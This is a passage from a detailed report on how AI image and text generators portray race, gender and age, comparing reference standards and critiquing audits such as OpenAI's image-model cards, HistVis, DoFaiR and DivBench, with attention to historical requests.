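The world figures come from *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026). Nobody publishes global statistics on race, so for most countries the paper assigns the whole population to a single racial group. The racial shares for doctors come from an example in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), which presents software that asks a language model to look up such numbers. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) cites Bloomberg for the share of women. The US population figures are from the 2020 census.

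No set of pictures can be both 11% and 58% white, so no output meets every standard. The two American rows show similar shares of white people but different shares of women and Asian people. Asian people are about 6% of the US population and nearly 20% of its doctors.

A request about the past adds another candidate. Take "a person farming in the 18th century":

| Standard | What the pictures would show |
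|---|---|
| Equal shares | The same number of farmers from every racial group, half of them women |
| World population today | About one white farmer in nine |
| The user's country today | Mostly white farmers for a user in Norway, almost all Black farmers for one in Nigeria |
| The profession today | Mostly farmers in Asia and Africa |
| The past society | White farmers in Norfolk, Bengali farmers in Bengal, and both white and enslaved Black farm workers in Virginia |

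Only the last row uses evidence about the 18th century. It gives no single answer because the request includes a date but no place. If the society is the whole world, most of the farmers should be Asian, since about two-thirds of people then lived in Asia and about a fifth in Europe.

### Measuring variety and distance

The simplest measure is the share of pictures that show each group. Researchers combine these shares into a single number in several ways.

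Normalised Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its pictures over K groups, where pᵢ is the share of group i:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

The score is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. It doesn't depend on which group is which, so a set that is 90% white and 10% Black scores the same as the reverse. A set of pictures of Norfolk farmers that matched the historical population would score close to 0.

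OpenAI also reports how often a prompt produces more than one group when the model runs it 20 times. This test is easy to pass, because even if each picture has only a 10% chance of showing someone outside the most common group, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Neither measure requires a reference population. Total variation distance does, because it compares the model's shares P with a chosen standard Q:

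distance = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The distance is the fraction of pictures that a developer would have to replace to match the standard. If a model's pictures of doctors matched the US medical profession perfectly, their distance on the three racial columns in the first table would be 0 from US doctors, 0.09 from the US population, 0.30 from equal shares and 0.44 from the world population. The developer would therefore have to replace nearly half the pictures to match the world population.

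### OpenAI's results from March 2025

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it published demographic results for prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and for groups such as three construction workers.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White, prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| Male, prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| White, prompts for groups | 81% | 64% |
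| Male, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| One-person prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| One-person prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Race entropy, one-person prompts | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gender entropy, one-person prompts | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Every measure in the table moved towards greater variety, but not every group's share increased. In prompts for one person, the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% and the share of Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%.

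For one-person prompts, GPT-4o's pictures were 67% white, 19% Black, 5% Latino, 5% Middle Eastern, 2% East Asian, 2% Indian and 0% Southeast Asian. Those shares give an entropy of about 1.04, which is 0.53 of the 1.95 maximum for seven groups, but OpenAI reported 0.36.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, although this isn't explicit in the card. Suppose one prompt always produces white doctors and another always produces Black cleaners. Each has an entropy of 0, so the average is 0, but half of the combined pictures show white people and half show Black people. Pooling prompts can therefore make a model look varied even if it shows only one race for each job. Small samples also lower the measured entropy, since 20 pictures will often miss rare groups.

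The gap is much larger for gender. A split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of about 0.74, compared with OpenAI's 0.27. In 54% of the one-person prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. A user who asked repeatedly for one job would often have seen only men or only women, which a reader couldn't tell from the overall share of 21% women.

OpenAI wrote that its data doesn't suggest "a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of characteristics like gender or race, and that its choices might not match the make-up of any particular region. Yet it treated higher entropy as progress towards "a more representative model". Entropy is highest when every group has an equal share, so OpenAI was counting movement towards equal shares as improvement without adopting equal shares as the goal. Its 2.0 and 2.5 image cards from 2026 contain no comparable figures.

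### How the standard changes the verdict

Hammad and Sowah asked four models for 50 pictures of each of 30 professions and tested the results against an even split of men and women. Their figures for "a doctor" rank the models differently if the standard is the actual profession:

| Model | Women | Gap from 50% | Gap from the real 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 82% | 32 points | 43 points |
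| Meta's Emu | 12% | 38 points | 27 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade | 0% | 50 points | 39 points |

Of the pilots DALL·E 3 drew, 73% were women, while women are under 6% of airline pilots. Its results are the closest of the four models to an even split but the furthest from the profession's actual makeup, even though two of the others drew no women at all.

These results also conflict with OpenAI's finding that DALL·E 3 drew men in 86% of its pictures of individuals. Hammad and Sowah used the developer interface, which rewrote "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman. The two teams also used different prompts, so both results could be correct for the system each tested.

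Several audits from 2026 use other standards. *EmergencyBias* (2026) compared seven models' pictures of emergencies with equal shares and found that all seven fell short, most of all on gender. Most of the people in crisis and most of the nearest bystanders were men. On the paper's bias score, where lower means closer to equal shares, GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 24.6 and Qwen-Image-2512 averaged 37.1. Equal shares are a questionable standard for age here, because older people have more medical emergencies.

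Employment figures give a firmer standard, but using them also requires choices. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used a US figure of 46% women for "cleaner", which combines janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89% women). A model that drew women in 46% of its pictures of cleaners would match the combined figure but not the figure for either job.

The comparison also depends on which country's data is used. *BAFIS* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested drew fewer men in technical and engineering jobs than German employment statistics imply. Earlier work found that models exaggerated the gender gaps in US labour data, but *BAFIS* found no such exaggeration relative to the German data. The comparison is rough because the German occupational categories don't match the 151 jobs in the prompts.

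*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the racial makeup of images from three models with US census data, using 100 pictures for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. The average total variation distance was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore", Imagen's pictures had a smaller share than the census.

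Stable Diffusion did worst partly because it drew many Asian people. Mucher and colleagues point out that this output would look more typical by a global standard. They don't recommend census accuracy as the goal, and they leave it to schools and other institutions to decide whether pictures of lawyers, for example, should match the US profession, which is about 5% Black, or show a more equal future.

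Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of standard on eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, using a neutral request for a portrait to generate 1,000 faces from each. Three models produced white faces in more than 80% of pictures, though white people make up 11% of the world's population. Some of the Western models came much closer to US and European population figures. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, produced about 90% Asian faces, which is close to the share in China's population but far from the share in the world's.

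Some faults appear whichever population is used as the standard. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces, and older adults were underrepresented compared with every population the researchers used. Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found a similar skew toward young adults in Google's and OpenAI's models, with an average age of 31.7 in OpenAI's pictures and more than five years younger in Google's. Wei and colleagues also added emotions to the request, and asking for a disgusted person raised the average white share from 49% to 81%. A population's racial make-up doesn't depend on its members' emotions, so this shift is a fault under any standard.

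Separate totals for race, sex and age can hide how rarely a model draws some combinations of them. One version of Flux drew 36% women and 9% Black people, but only 1.9% of its faces were young Black women. Across all eight models the average was 1.3%, compared with about 5.3% expected from the world's population.

Nizam and Davis suggest making the choice of standard explicit. In their system, the user selects equal shares, a country, the world or a custom mix. The software then divides the pictures among groups in those proportions and records the target, so anyone can check the result. They acknowledge that this doesn't determine which target is correct. It would at least let critics argue about a stated target.

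### HistVis and the accuracy of unaltered models

All of these audits concern the present. The main study of the past is *Synthetic History*, for which De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić made a set of pictures called HistVis. They combined 100 activities, such as farming and listening to music, with ten periods (the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and five decades of the 20th). Three open models (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell) each generated ten pictures per combination, 30,000 in all. Every prompt had the form "a person [activity] in the [period]" and did not specify race, sex or place.

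The researchers first looked for anachronisms, or objects that didn't exist in the period. GPT-4o suggested what might go wrong with each prompt, and then GPT-4o and two other AI models answered yes-or-no questions about the picture. A majority vote decided. The share of pictures with at least one anachronism varied a great deal by model:

| Model | By century, 17th to 20th | By decade |
|---|---|---|
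| Stable Diffusion 3 | 15% to just over 20% | 25% for the 1930s, 10% for the 1990s |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 12% to 13% | Similar pattern to Stable Diffusion 3, but milder |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Under 5% | 3.3% to 6.4% |

Modern clothing was the most common error. Other pictures showed headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić think the activity often overrides the date, so "listening to music" produces headphones whatever the century. In a check on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the automated method agreed with the majority of human judges 75% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, particularly the low ones.

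For the demographic part, software classified each face by sex and as one of seven races. The researchers had no historical records covering so many activities and periods, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible demographic mix for each activity and period. They describe these estimates as a coarse starting point and no substitute for historians.

By this measure, the models usually drew too many white people, especially in the earlier periods. FLUX.1 also drew too many men cooking before the 20th century, and too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries. In its farming pictures, averaged across periods, the share of white people exceeded the estimate by 58 percentage points, while the shares of East Asian and Indian people fell short by 29 and 20 points. All the racial shortfalls add up to a total variation distance of about 0.76. The gender results for farming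 are unusable because the paper's table shows too many women while its text describes too many men.

The 58 points depend heavily on the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o, which were to consider the whole world and avoid focusing on one region such as Europe. A white farmer in an English field therefore counts towards the excess, even if the picture is accurate for 18th-century Norfolk. HistVis didn't record where each scene seemed to take place, so it can't distinguish images that show the wrong people for their location from images set in an unexpected location.

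The estimates are also hard to check. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared GPT-4o's with figures from Our World in Data, a site that compiles long-run statistics, and found an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their check used continents instead of races, covered only education, farming and work, and began in the 19th century. For that century, GPT-4o's estimate of Europe's share was off by 17 points and Claude's by 47. An error of 17 points wouldn't remove a white excess of 58 points, but it could easily reverse some of the smaller findings.

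Even so, HistVis gives evidence that leaving a model alone doesn't make its images accurate. The anachronisms are errors in any country. One of the gender results is too, and recognizing it doesn't require a language model's estimate. For the 17th century, Stable Diffusion XL drew about 930 men and 70 women across activities that included cooking, embracing a child and laughing with a friend, but no society was 93% male in its ordinary life.

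The evidence on race is weaker. These models' pictures of the past are much whiter than the world was, but the evidence does not show whether they are whiter than the places they depict. All three are also open models from 2025 or earlier, and newer commercial systems may do better.

### When the make-up of a group is unknown

Historians can't give demographic percentages for many past groups. When statistics are missing, the system that Nizam and Davis built shows six skin types equally often unless the user chooses another mix. That may be reasonable for "a smiling person", but for a medieval Norfolk village it would imply that all six skin types were equally common, which a lack of records doesn't support.

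A range of plausible answers suits such cases better than a single figure. For example, estimates of the Black share of cowboys on the cattle trails run from Kenneth Porter's 25% down to much lower census-based figures. If a developer accepts anything from 5% to 25%, a set of pictures with 15% Black cowboys would have no measurable error, while a set with 60% would be 35 points above the range. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* reports that some audits of present-day pictures already accept any result within a threshold. Setting the width of the range would still require judgment, but historians could debate it openly.

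When a request names no place, the model can choose a place first and then a person. For the 18th-century farmer, it could pick a region with probability proportional to its population at the time, then draw a person, crops and clothes that fit that region. Over many requests the farmers would vary widely, and each picture could still be accurate. A teacher in England who expected a local farmer might get a rice grower in China instead, so this works best when the system also labels the place.

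### The limits of seven races

All of these comparisons also depend on how software sorts faces. HistVis used FairFace, a program with seven categories: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. A second program assigned the same race about 91% of the time, after the researchers merged the East Asian and Southeast Asian categories. Agreement between two programs doesn't prove that either is right, and a generated person has no ancestry to check the labels against.

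Some racial and ethnic categories are much harder to identify from faces than others. In a small test with 19 people, Wei and colleagues found that human raters identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Wei and colleagues merged those three groups into "Others", which made the measurements more stable but made it impossible to tell which group was missing. In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, the classifier labelled faces as Hispanic that the human reviewers considered white, and the reviewers often disagreed with each other about that category. Nizam and Davis measure skin tone instead of inferring race from faces. Skin tone is easier to observe, but it isn't enough to distinguish an Indian farmer from a Brazilian one.

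The standard also depends on the number of categories. For the same population, equal shares would make white people 14% of the pictures with seven groups and 25% with four.

When a request is set in the past, the categories can also miss differences that mattered at the time. "Latino" meant nothing to a farmer in Mexico in 1750, whose standing depended on whether officials classed him as Spanish, Indian or one of several mixtures. In Ireland in the same year, the law restricted how Catholics could own land, but a classifier would label a Catholic tenant and his Protestant landlord both as white men.

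## Whether a system can tell when a range of people is wrong

A developer can aim for both varied firefighters and accurate German soldiers if the system can tell the two requests apart. Pictures like Gemini's soldiers are then an engineering fault that better sorting of requests would fix. Otherwise, one rule has to cover both requests, and the developer must accept either historically false variety in some pictures or stereotypes in others.

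To tell when a range of people is wrong, a system must recognise that a request refers to a group whose demographic make-up limits who can appear, and it must know what that make-up was. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on models that are now old.

### DoFaiR, the first measurement

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much historical accuracy an image model loses when someone adds a diversity instruction. Its test set, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry pairs an event since 1700 with a group of people who took part in it.

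GPT-4o, a language model, did most of the work of building the dataset. It proposed events for each combination of period, continent and majority group, then wrote search questions about who had taken part. A program collected passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used them to label which races or sexes were present and which was dominant. Two student volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

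The labels list which groups were present, but not how many people belonged to each. The US Senate had one Black member in 1870, so its entry for that year would list both white and Black people. A picture in which nearly half the senators were Black would therefore get full marks.

DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 drew "the representative people" in each role, first from a plain request and then from one that added either "from diverse racial groups" or a statement that anyone could hold the role, whatever their skin colour. The gender entries used matching phrases about gender. The classifier FairFace then sorted every face into one of seven races and one of two sexes.

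Wan and colleagues calculated four scores. Suppose everyone in a role was white, and the picture shows mostly white people with a few Black, Indian and East Asian people among them:

| Score | What it measures | Result for this picture |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-group accuracy | Whether the most common race is the right one | 7/7 = 100% |
| Involved-group accuracy | For how many of the seven races the picture is right about presence or absence | 4/7 = 57% |
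| Involved-group F1 | The same comparison, balancing groups wrongly added against groups left out | 0.40 for groups present and 0.67 for groups absent, before weighting |
| Diversity divergence | Groups shown minus groups really present, divided by seven | (4 − 1)/7 = 3/7 = 43% |

The target for divergence is zero, but a picture can score zero and still be inaccurate, because the score doesn't measure which groups appear. For example, a picture of this all-white role would also score zero if it showed only Indian people.

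These are DALL·E 3's results for race with the phrase "from diverse racial groups", including three attempts to repair the damage:

| Request | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| With the diversity phrase | 72.3% | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 21.1% |
| Diversity phrase and facts from a language model's memory | 80.0% | 66.1% | 22.0% |
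| Diversity phrase and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 15.0% |

Multiplying the divergence by seven gives the average number of surplus races in a picture, which was 1.3 for the plain request, 2.0 with the diversity phrase and 1.0 with retrieved facts. Stable Diffusion's involved-group accuracy also fell with the diversity phrase, from 63.7% to 58.6%.

More variety didn't always make the pictures less accurate. Across both phrases, DALL·E 3's pictures became more varied in 55% of the race cases, and in about a third of those cases they did not become less accurate. The average race entry lists more than two races, so many of the roles were already racially mixed.

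The paper's headline figure, a 182% average rise in divergence, is less reliable than the race results because of a probable copying error. The DALL·E 3 gender scores for one phrase match Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places.

### What DoFaiR does not settle

The most serious objection is that the added phrase explicitly asked for diversity. A human illustrator told to draw the Founding Fathers "from diverse racial groups" would be right to draw several races, and DALL·E 3 was arguably following the same kind of instruction. DoFaiR therefore measures the damage from a blanket instruction, much like the one OpenAI added to DALL·E 2 prompts in 2022. It doesn't test whether a system told to use its judgment would have made an exception for the Founding Fathers.

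The pictures were also inaccurate without the added phrase, but the dominant-group scores make this hard to see. A picture that shows the wrong race as dominant still scores 5/7, or 71%, because the formula counts the other five of the seven races as correct. DALL·E 3 scored 77.4% without the phrase, which is not far above that.

Hidden prompt rewriting may explain some of this. The researchers used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface with default settings, which may have added descriptions of people even to the plain requests. But Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't rewrite prompts, and its plain pictures were about as inaccurate.

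Classifier errors probably also made some pictures seem more diverse than they were. If a picture shows ten white men and the classifier is right about each face 95% of the time, the chance that it mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and a single mistake adds a race to the picture's labels. *BiasIG* (2026), a later benchmark, excludes FairFace-type classifiers because they often confuse the main subject with people in the background. Classifier errors affect the plain and altered pictures alike, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the fall from 64.9% to 56.6%.

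Both models are now old, and Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating images of people. DoFaiR also covers only the period from 1700 onward, so it includes no Vikings or medieval popes.

### Looking up the facts first

The two repairs that add facts are versions of what the researchers call Fact-Augmented Intervention. The version with retrieved facts works like this:

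1. The system receives a request with a diversity phrase attached.
2. It turns the event and the role into search questions and collects passages from Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and works out which races or sexes took part.
4. The language model writes its conclusion as an instruction for an image model.
5. The system adds that instruction to the request, leaving the diversity phrase in place, and DALL·E 3 draws the picture.

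The other version skips the search and relies on what the language model learned in training. For race, the version with retrieved facts had higher involved-group accuracy with both diversity phrases, reaching 69.5% with the second. For gender, each version did better with one of the two phrases. The longer prompts made Stable Diffusion produce distorted pictures, so the researchers tested the repairs only on DALL·E 3.

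Telling the language model to think step by step, without giving it any facts, had mixed results. For race, it brought accuracy almost back to the level of the plain request. But in one gender example, the model correctly reasoned that only men had taken part, then planned a picture with women anyway. It followed the diversity phrase because it had no instruction to give the fact priority.

The researchers had used GPT-4o and Wikipedia passages to write the answer key, and they retrieved the passages for their repair with the same kind of search questions. The system was therefore given information close to what it was graded on. The result shows that an image model can use correct facts when it gets them. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system would find the right facts for an obscure regiment or a town with no Wikipedia article.

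Nizam and Davis built a later, related method in which a language model returns target shares with its sources and a confidence estimate. For historical subjects, a system could use that estimate to follow the shares closely when a group is well documented and allow more variation when evidence is limited. Their examples are modern professions, though, so nobody has shown that the estimates would be reliable for the past.

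### Sorting requests before drawing

DoFaiR's repairs add facts to every request. A system could instead first decide whether a request leaves race or sex open, and add variety only if it does. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested this with DivBench, a set of 60 prompts. Twenty leave both race and sex open ("farmer"), 20 imply one sex ("pope") and 20 imply one race ("samurai").

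Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the groups shown in the pictures that belong there, and recall is the share of the groups that belong in the pictures that are shown. If a model draws both male and female popes, its precision on gender is 1/2 and its recall is 1. If it draws only male chief executives, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2.

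Nine image models each produced 100 pictures per prompt. Nearly all had high precision and much lower recall, meaning that they rarely added people who didn't belong but showed too little variety among those who did. Google's Imagen 3, the model behind Gemini's relaunched pictures of people, followed this pattern. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It had the best recall but more often added people who didn't belong, which fits its users' complaints.

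Friedrich and colleagues then tried to improve one of the models, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding random races and sexes to every prompt increased variety but also altered the popes. They also had the language model Llama 3 repeatedly complete a sentence about the sex and descent of the person in the prompt, then added the majority answer to the prompt. This method produced pictures with the highest precision and recall of any they compared, including Firefly.

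This is the best evidence that the sorting is possible. Llama 3 is not an especially strong model by current standards, and the successful method was prompt rewriting, the same step that probably caused Gemini's failures. But this time the rewriter first checked whom the request was about.

But most of the 60 prompts are easy, and some answers in the key are doubtful. The key treats the race of a "suffragette" as fixed, yet Sophia Duleep Singh, a prominent British suffragette, was the daughter of an Indian maharaja. It also lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a set race, which looks like a mistake. "Wehrmacht soldier" is the prompt closest to Gemini's most notorious picture, but it appears only in the gender column, so it tests whether a model draws women, not whether it draws Black or Asian men.

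Other researchers have sorted by wording alone. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, divide prompts into "explicit" ones, which contain clear gender cues, and "neutral" ones, which don't specify gender. Their method keeps the stated gender in the first kind and aims for this ratio in the second:

P(male | neutral prompt) / P(female | neutral prompt) ≈ 1

That works for "a female doctor" and "a doctor". But "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify gender either, so the formula calls for as many women as men unless the system treats the army and the date as gender cues.

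### The medieval blacksmith

*FairImagen* changes the text embedding before the image model uses it, without explicitly sorting requests. It uses short prompts labelled by sex or race, such as one about a lady at a computer, to find the directions in the embedding that separate the groups. It suppresses those directions, then adds some random variation along them so that the people don't all look androgynous. Across 100 professions, a gender score that runs from 0 (everyone of one sex) to 1 (an even split) rose from 0.17 to 0.56.

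The researchers then tested the prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". A rival method that wrote male and female versions of each prompt produced some female blacksmiths. *FairImagen* still drew mostly men, which the paper presents as respect for "contextually justified" gender.

However, the method does not check whether the gender is justified. The men remain because the model associates blacksmiths with men so strongly that the change to the embedding does not override it. The model learned that association from its training pictures, which may or may not reflect the Middle Ages accurately.

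The model's association of popes and French kings with men happens to match history, since all of them were men. Most medieval blacksmiths were also men, but some smiths' wives and widows worked at the forge, so showing an occasional woman would be accurate. A method that follows the model's associations can't tell whether women were barred from a role or just uncommon in it.

A model's associations can also be wrong. DALL·E repeatedly pictured Ezekiel Gillespie as a white man, and preserving strong associations would have made this error worse. *FairImagen* tests its method only on gender, so it does not show whether the method would keep a 1943 soldier white or a Zulu warrior Black.

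### Difference awareness in language models

In most of these systems, a language model fills in what a request leaves out, so how it handles fairness matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that developers have mostly tested whether models treat every group the same, and have neglected cases where a correct answer requires telling groups apart. They open with Gemini's soldiers, and add that Gemini also recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. A model that ignored all group differences could do perfectly well on 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed.

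Their replacement has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in only half of each set. Four sets concern facts, such as which jobs over-represent which groups or when US law lets an employer consider religion. The other four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

There are two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, but also picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't:

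difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60
contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

Random guessing scores 1/3 on both measures. In late 2024 the researchers tested ten models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

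Instructions to be unbiased nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on questions of fact. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to identify differences led them to report differences where there were none. Wang and colleagues concluded that no single prompt is likely to make a model differentiate only when it should.

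These are multiple-choice questions for text models, so they don't show what an image system would draw. But they suggest why a general instruction to be inclusive could make a system worse at spotting the exceptions.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is more hopeful. It suggests that models can often recognise a relevant difference, but default to equal treatment when they must spot the difference and decide how to respond in one step. The researchers separated the steps, so that a model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers. This gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The ten models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6.

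Splitting the task moved some of the errors into the first step. Even when the researchers supplied the correct answer to that step, the final decision sometimes failed to improve. Similarly, DALL·E 3's helper had correctly identified that only men took part, but its plan still included women. Zhang and colleagues also used only the four sets about values. They left out the factual ones because a wrong answer there might come from missing knowledge, which is much of the problem with historical pictures.

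Some conflict would remain even with perfect sorting. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. If a real group was 95% male, for example, no set of pictures can both match it and show equal numbers of men and women. But a developer doesn't have to choose the same aim for every request. *Fact-or-Fair*, the paper containing the proof, separates objective queries, which test knowledge of the world, from subjective ones, where a model shouldn't apply a group's statistics to an individual.

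### OpenAI's test for ahistorical pictures

OpenAI is the only large developer covered here that has published a score for this problem. In March 2025 it reported an automated test for "ahistorical and unrealistic bias", which checked whether a model changed people's attributes against the user's likely intent. The two examples are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is how often the people pictured have the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o's image generator scored 97%, which OpenAI described as saturating the test.

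The same model also showed more variety than DALL·E 3 for requests like "a doctor", which is encouraging. A model that had stopped varying people might have scored higher on the historical test, but it would have shown less variety. The newer model improved on both, which suggests that it was better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

The card leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result, including the number of prompts, how many of them concerned the past, and which ones failed. OpenAI chose only groups it considered uniform, so the test contains no mixed crews or armies. A model that draws white people by default would also pass on the Founding Fathers. Some recent models may do this, since Balestri found that two of them drew almost everyone as white. Requests for Haitian revolutionaries or Ming dynasty officials would distinguish such a model from one that draws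 historical groups accurately, but the card doesn't mention any.

A score of 97% also covers only one kind of mistake. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests for people, 100 concern a group that was in fact uniform. A system that sorts 97% of each kind of request correctly will wrongly vary the people in 3 requests and wrongly narrow the range in 297. The first error is more likely to go viral, but the second would affect about a hundred times as many users.

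OpenAI did not include the test in its *System Card* (2026) for the newer ChatGPT Images 2.0 or in its September 2026 card for version 2.5. Dropping a test on which its models had scored near the maximum might be reasonable, but OpenAI could have replaced it with a harder one. The omission matters more because the thinking mode in version 2.0 can reason and search the web before it draws, so it could in principle carry out every step of the fact-augmented method by itself. OpenAI hasn't reported how often the mode looks up who was present, or whether the pictures are more accurate when it does.

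A system could also check the finished picture. Both versions already use a reasoning model to inspect each picture before the user sees it. That model looks for breaches of policies on sexual content, hate, violence and similar matters, but a similar model could check whether the people in a picture fit the period.

*AnachroBench* (2026) tests how well models that read images judge historical consistency. It uses pairs of pictures, one original and one with an anachronistic object added. Models identified objects about equally well in both, but did much worse on the altered pictures when they had to relate the objects to the historical setting. Several open models had particular trouble. The test covers only objects, and judging whether a face belongs in a setting is probably harder than judging whether a wristwatch does.

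Other 2026 benchmarks also don't check which people appear in a historical scene. The history question in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) covers the technology, clothing, architecture and lifestyle of a period. A picture of Asian women in accurate 1943 German uniforms could meet all of these criteria. Nobody seems to have published a test of who appears in historical scenes made by the image systems in use today.

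### Ports, imperial armies and legends

The Founding Fathers are an easy case because the right answer is the same every time. Present-day tests suggest that models handle near-uniform groups much better than mixed ones. Mucher and colleagues found that all three models they tested came close to US census figures for people with the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, each held mostly by one racial group. Imagen 4 Fast's largest errors were for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. If the same holds for the past, a system could pass OpenAI's test and still fail on any mixed society.

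In 1914 about one in six seamen on British merchant ships was a lascar, a sailor recruited mostly in South Asia. The prompt "a British merchant crew in 1914" therefore calls for neither an all-white picture nor a sample of the world's population. The mix also varied from ship to ship, and the officers were usually white Britons, so a system would need information about the ship's route and who did which job. Sorting prompts into only "fixed" and "open" would give the wrong result either way. DoFaiR's labels are better because they allow for several groups at once, but they don't distinguish a crew with one lascar from a crew with twenty.

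For imperial armies, a small change in a prompt's wording can change whether a range of people is accurate. "A British soldier in 1915" suggests a man in the British Army, who was very probably white. "A soldier of the British Empire in 1915" could just as well be a Sikh or a Gurkha, since more than a million men of the Indian Army served overseas in the First World War. By the second century, many Roman legions recruited near their bases, so a legionary in North Africa was likely to be a local man. DivBench nevertheless treats "roman legionary" as having a fixed race. A system trained on that label would mark some accurate pictures as errors.

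Legendary figures are difficult for a different reason, which is that there is no historical population to match. King Arthur's Round Table, for example, comes from romances, one of which, a medieval Dutch poem, has a Black knight called Morien as its hero. The fact-augmented method assumes that there is a fact to find, so a language model that follows its instructions might make up a racial distribution for Camelot. The method would need a third possible answer, that the figure is legendary and the choice is a casting decision. DivBench has no such category, and neither does DoFaiR, whose entries are all supposed to be real events.

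## How the problem differs in written stories and role-play

A language model writing a story about King Arthur's knights can often avoid choosing their skin colour, because the story doesn't have to mention it.

Current models do this much more with race than with gender. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, write 51,840 short stories and character sketches about people in six jobs and 12 countries. Half of the prompts didn't specify the character's identity. Another model then searched the texts for explicit statements of identity and was told not to guess from names or jobs.

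The researchers collected 30 texts from each model for every combination of country, job and format. In the five countries where they could match race to census categories, the median share of texts that stated the character's race in those terms was zero for every model, and the highest share for any combination was 30%. The character's gender was usually clear in all 30 texts.

When language models do specify a character's gender, they can be as skewed as image models. Each of the six models created a US chief executive 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women, compared with 33% of real chief executives. Image models have mostly overrepresented men in such jobs.

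Some stories leave out gender too. Of the 23,800 animal stories that six models wrote for *Neutrality Bites* (2026), 57.2% avoided giving the main animal a gender or used a neutral pronoun such as "it". But GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories, compared with 39.8% of similar stories completed by people. A Mistral model wrote only nine stories with a female lead, and the lead was a cat in all nine.

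### What names and roles give away

A story can reveal a character's identity without describing it. Names and pronouns are the most obvious clues. In tests for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT gave characters with gendered pronouns names like Mark or Sarah, and characters without them neutral names like Alex. Occupations can reveal even more in a historical setting. In a story about an American railway in 1930, an informed reader will infer that "the Pullman porter" is almost certainly Black, because the company hired Black men for nearly all of those jobs. Readers also infer identity from speech, and will take a cook for an outsider if the writer spells out only the cook's accent.

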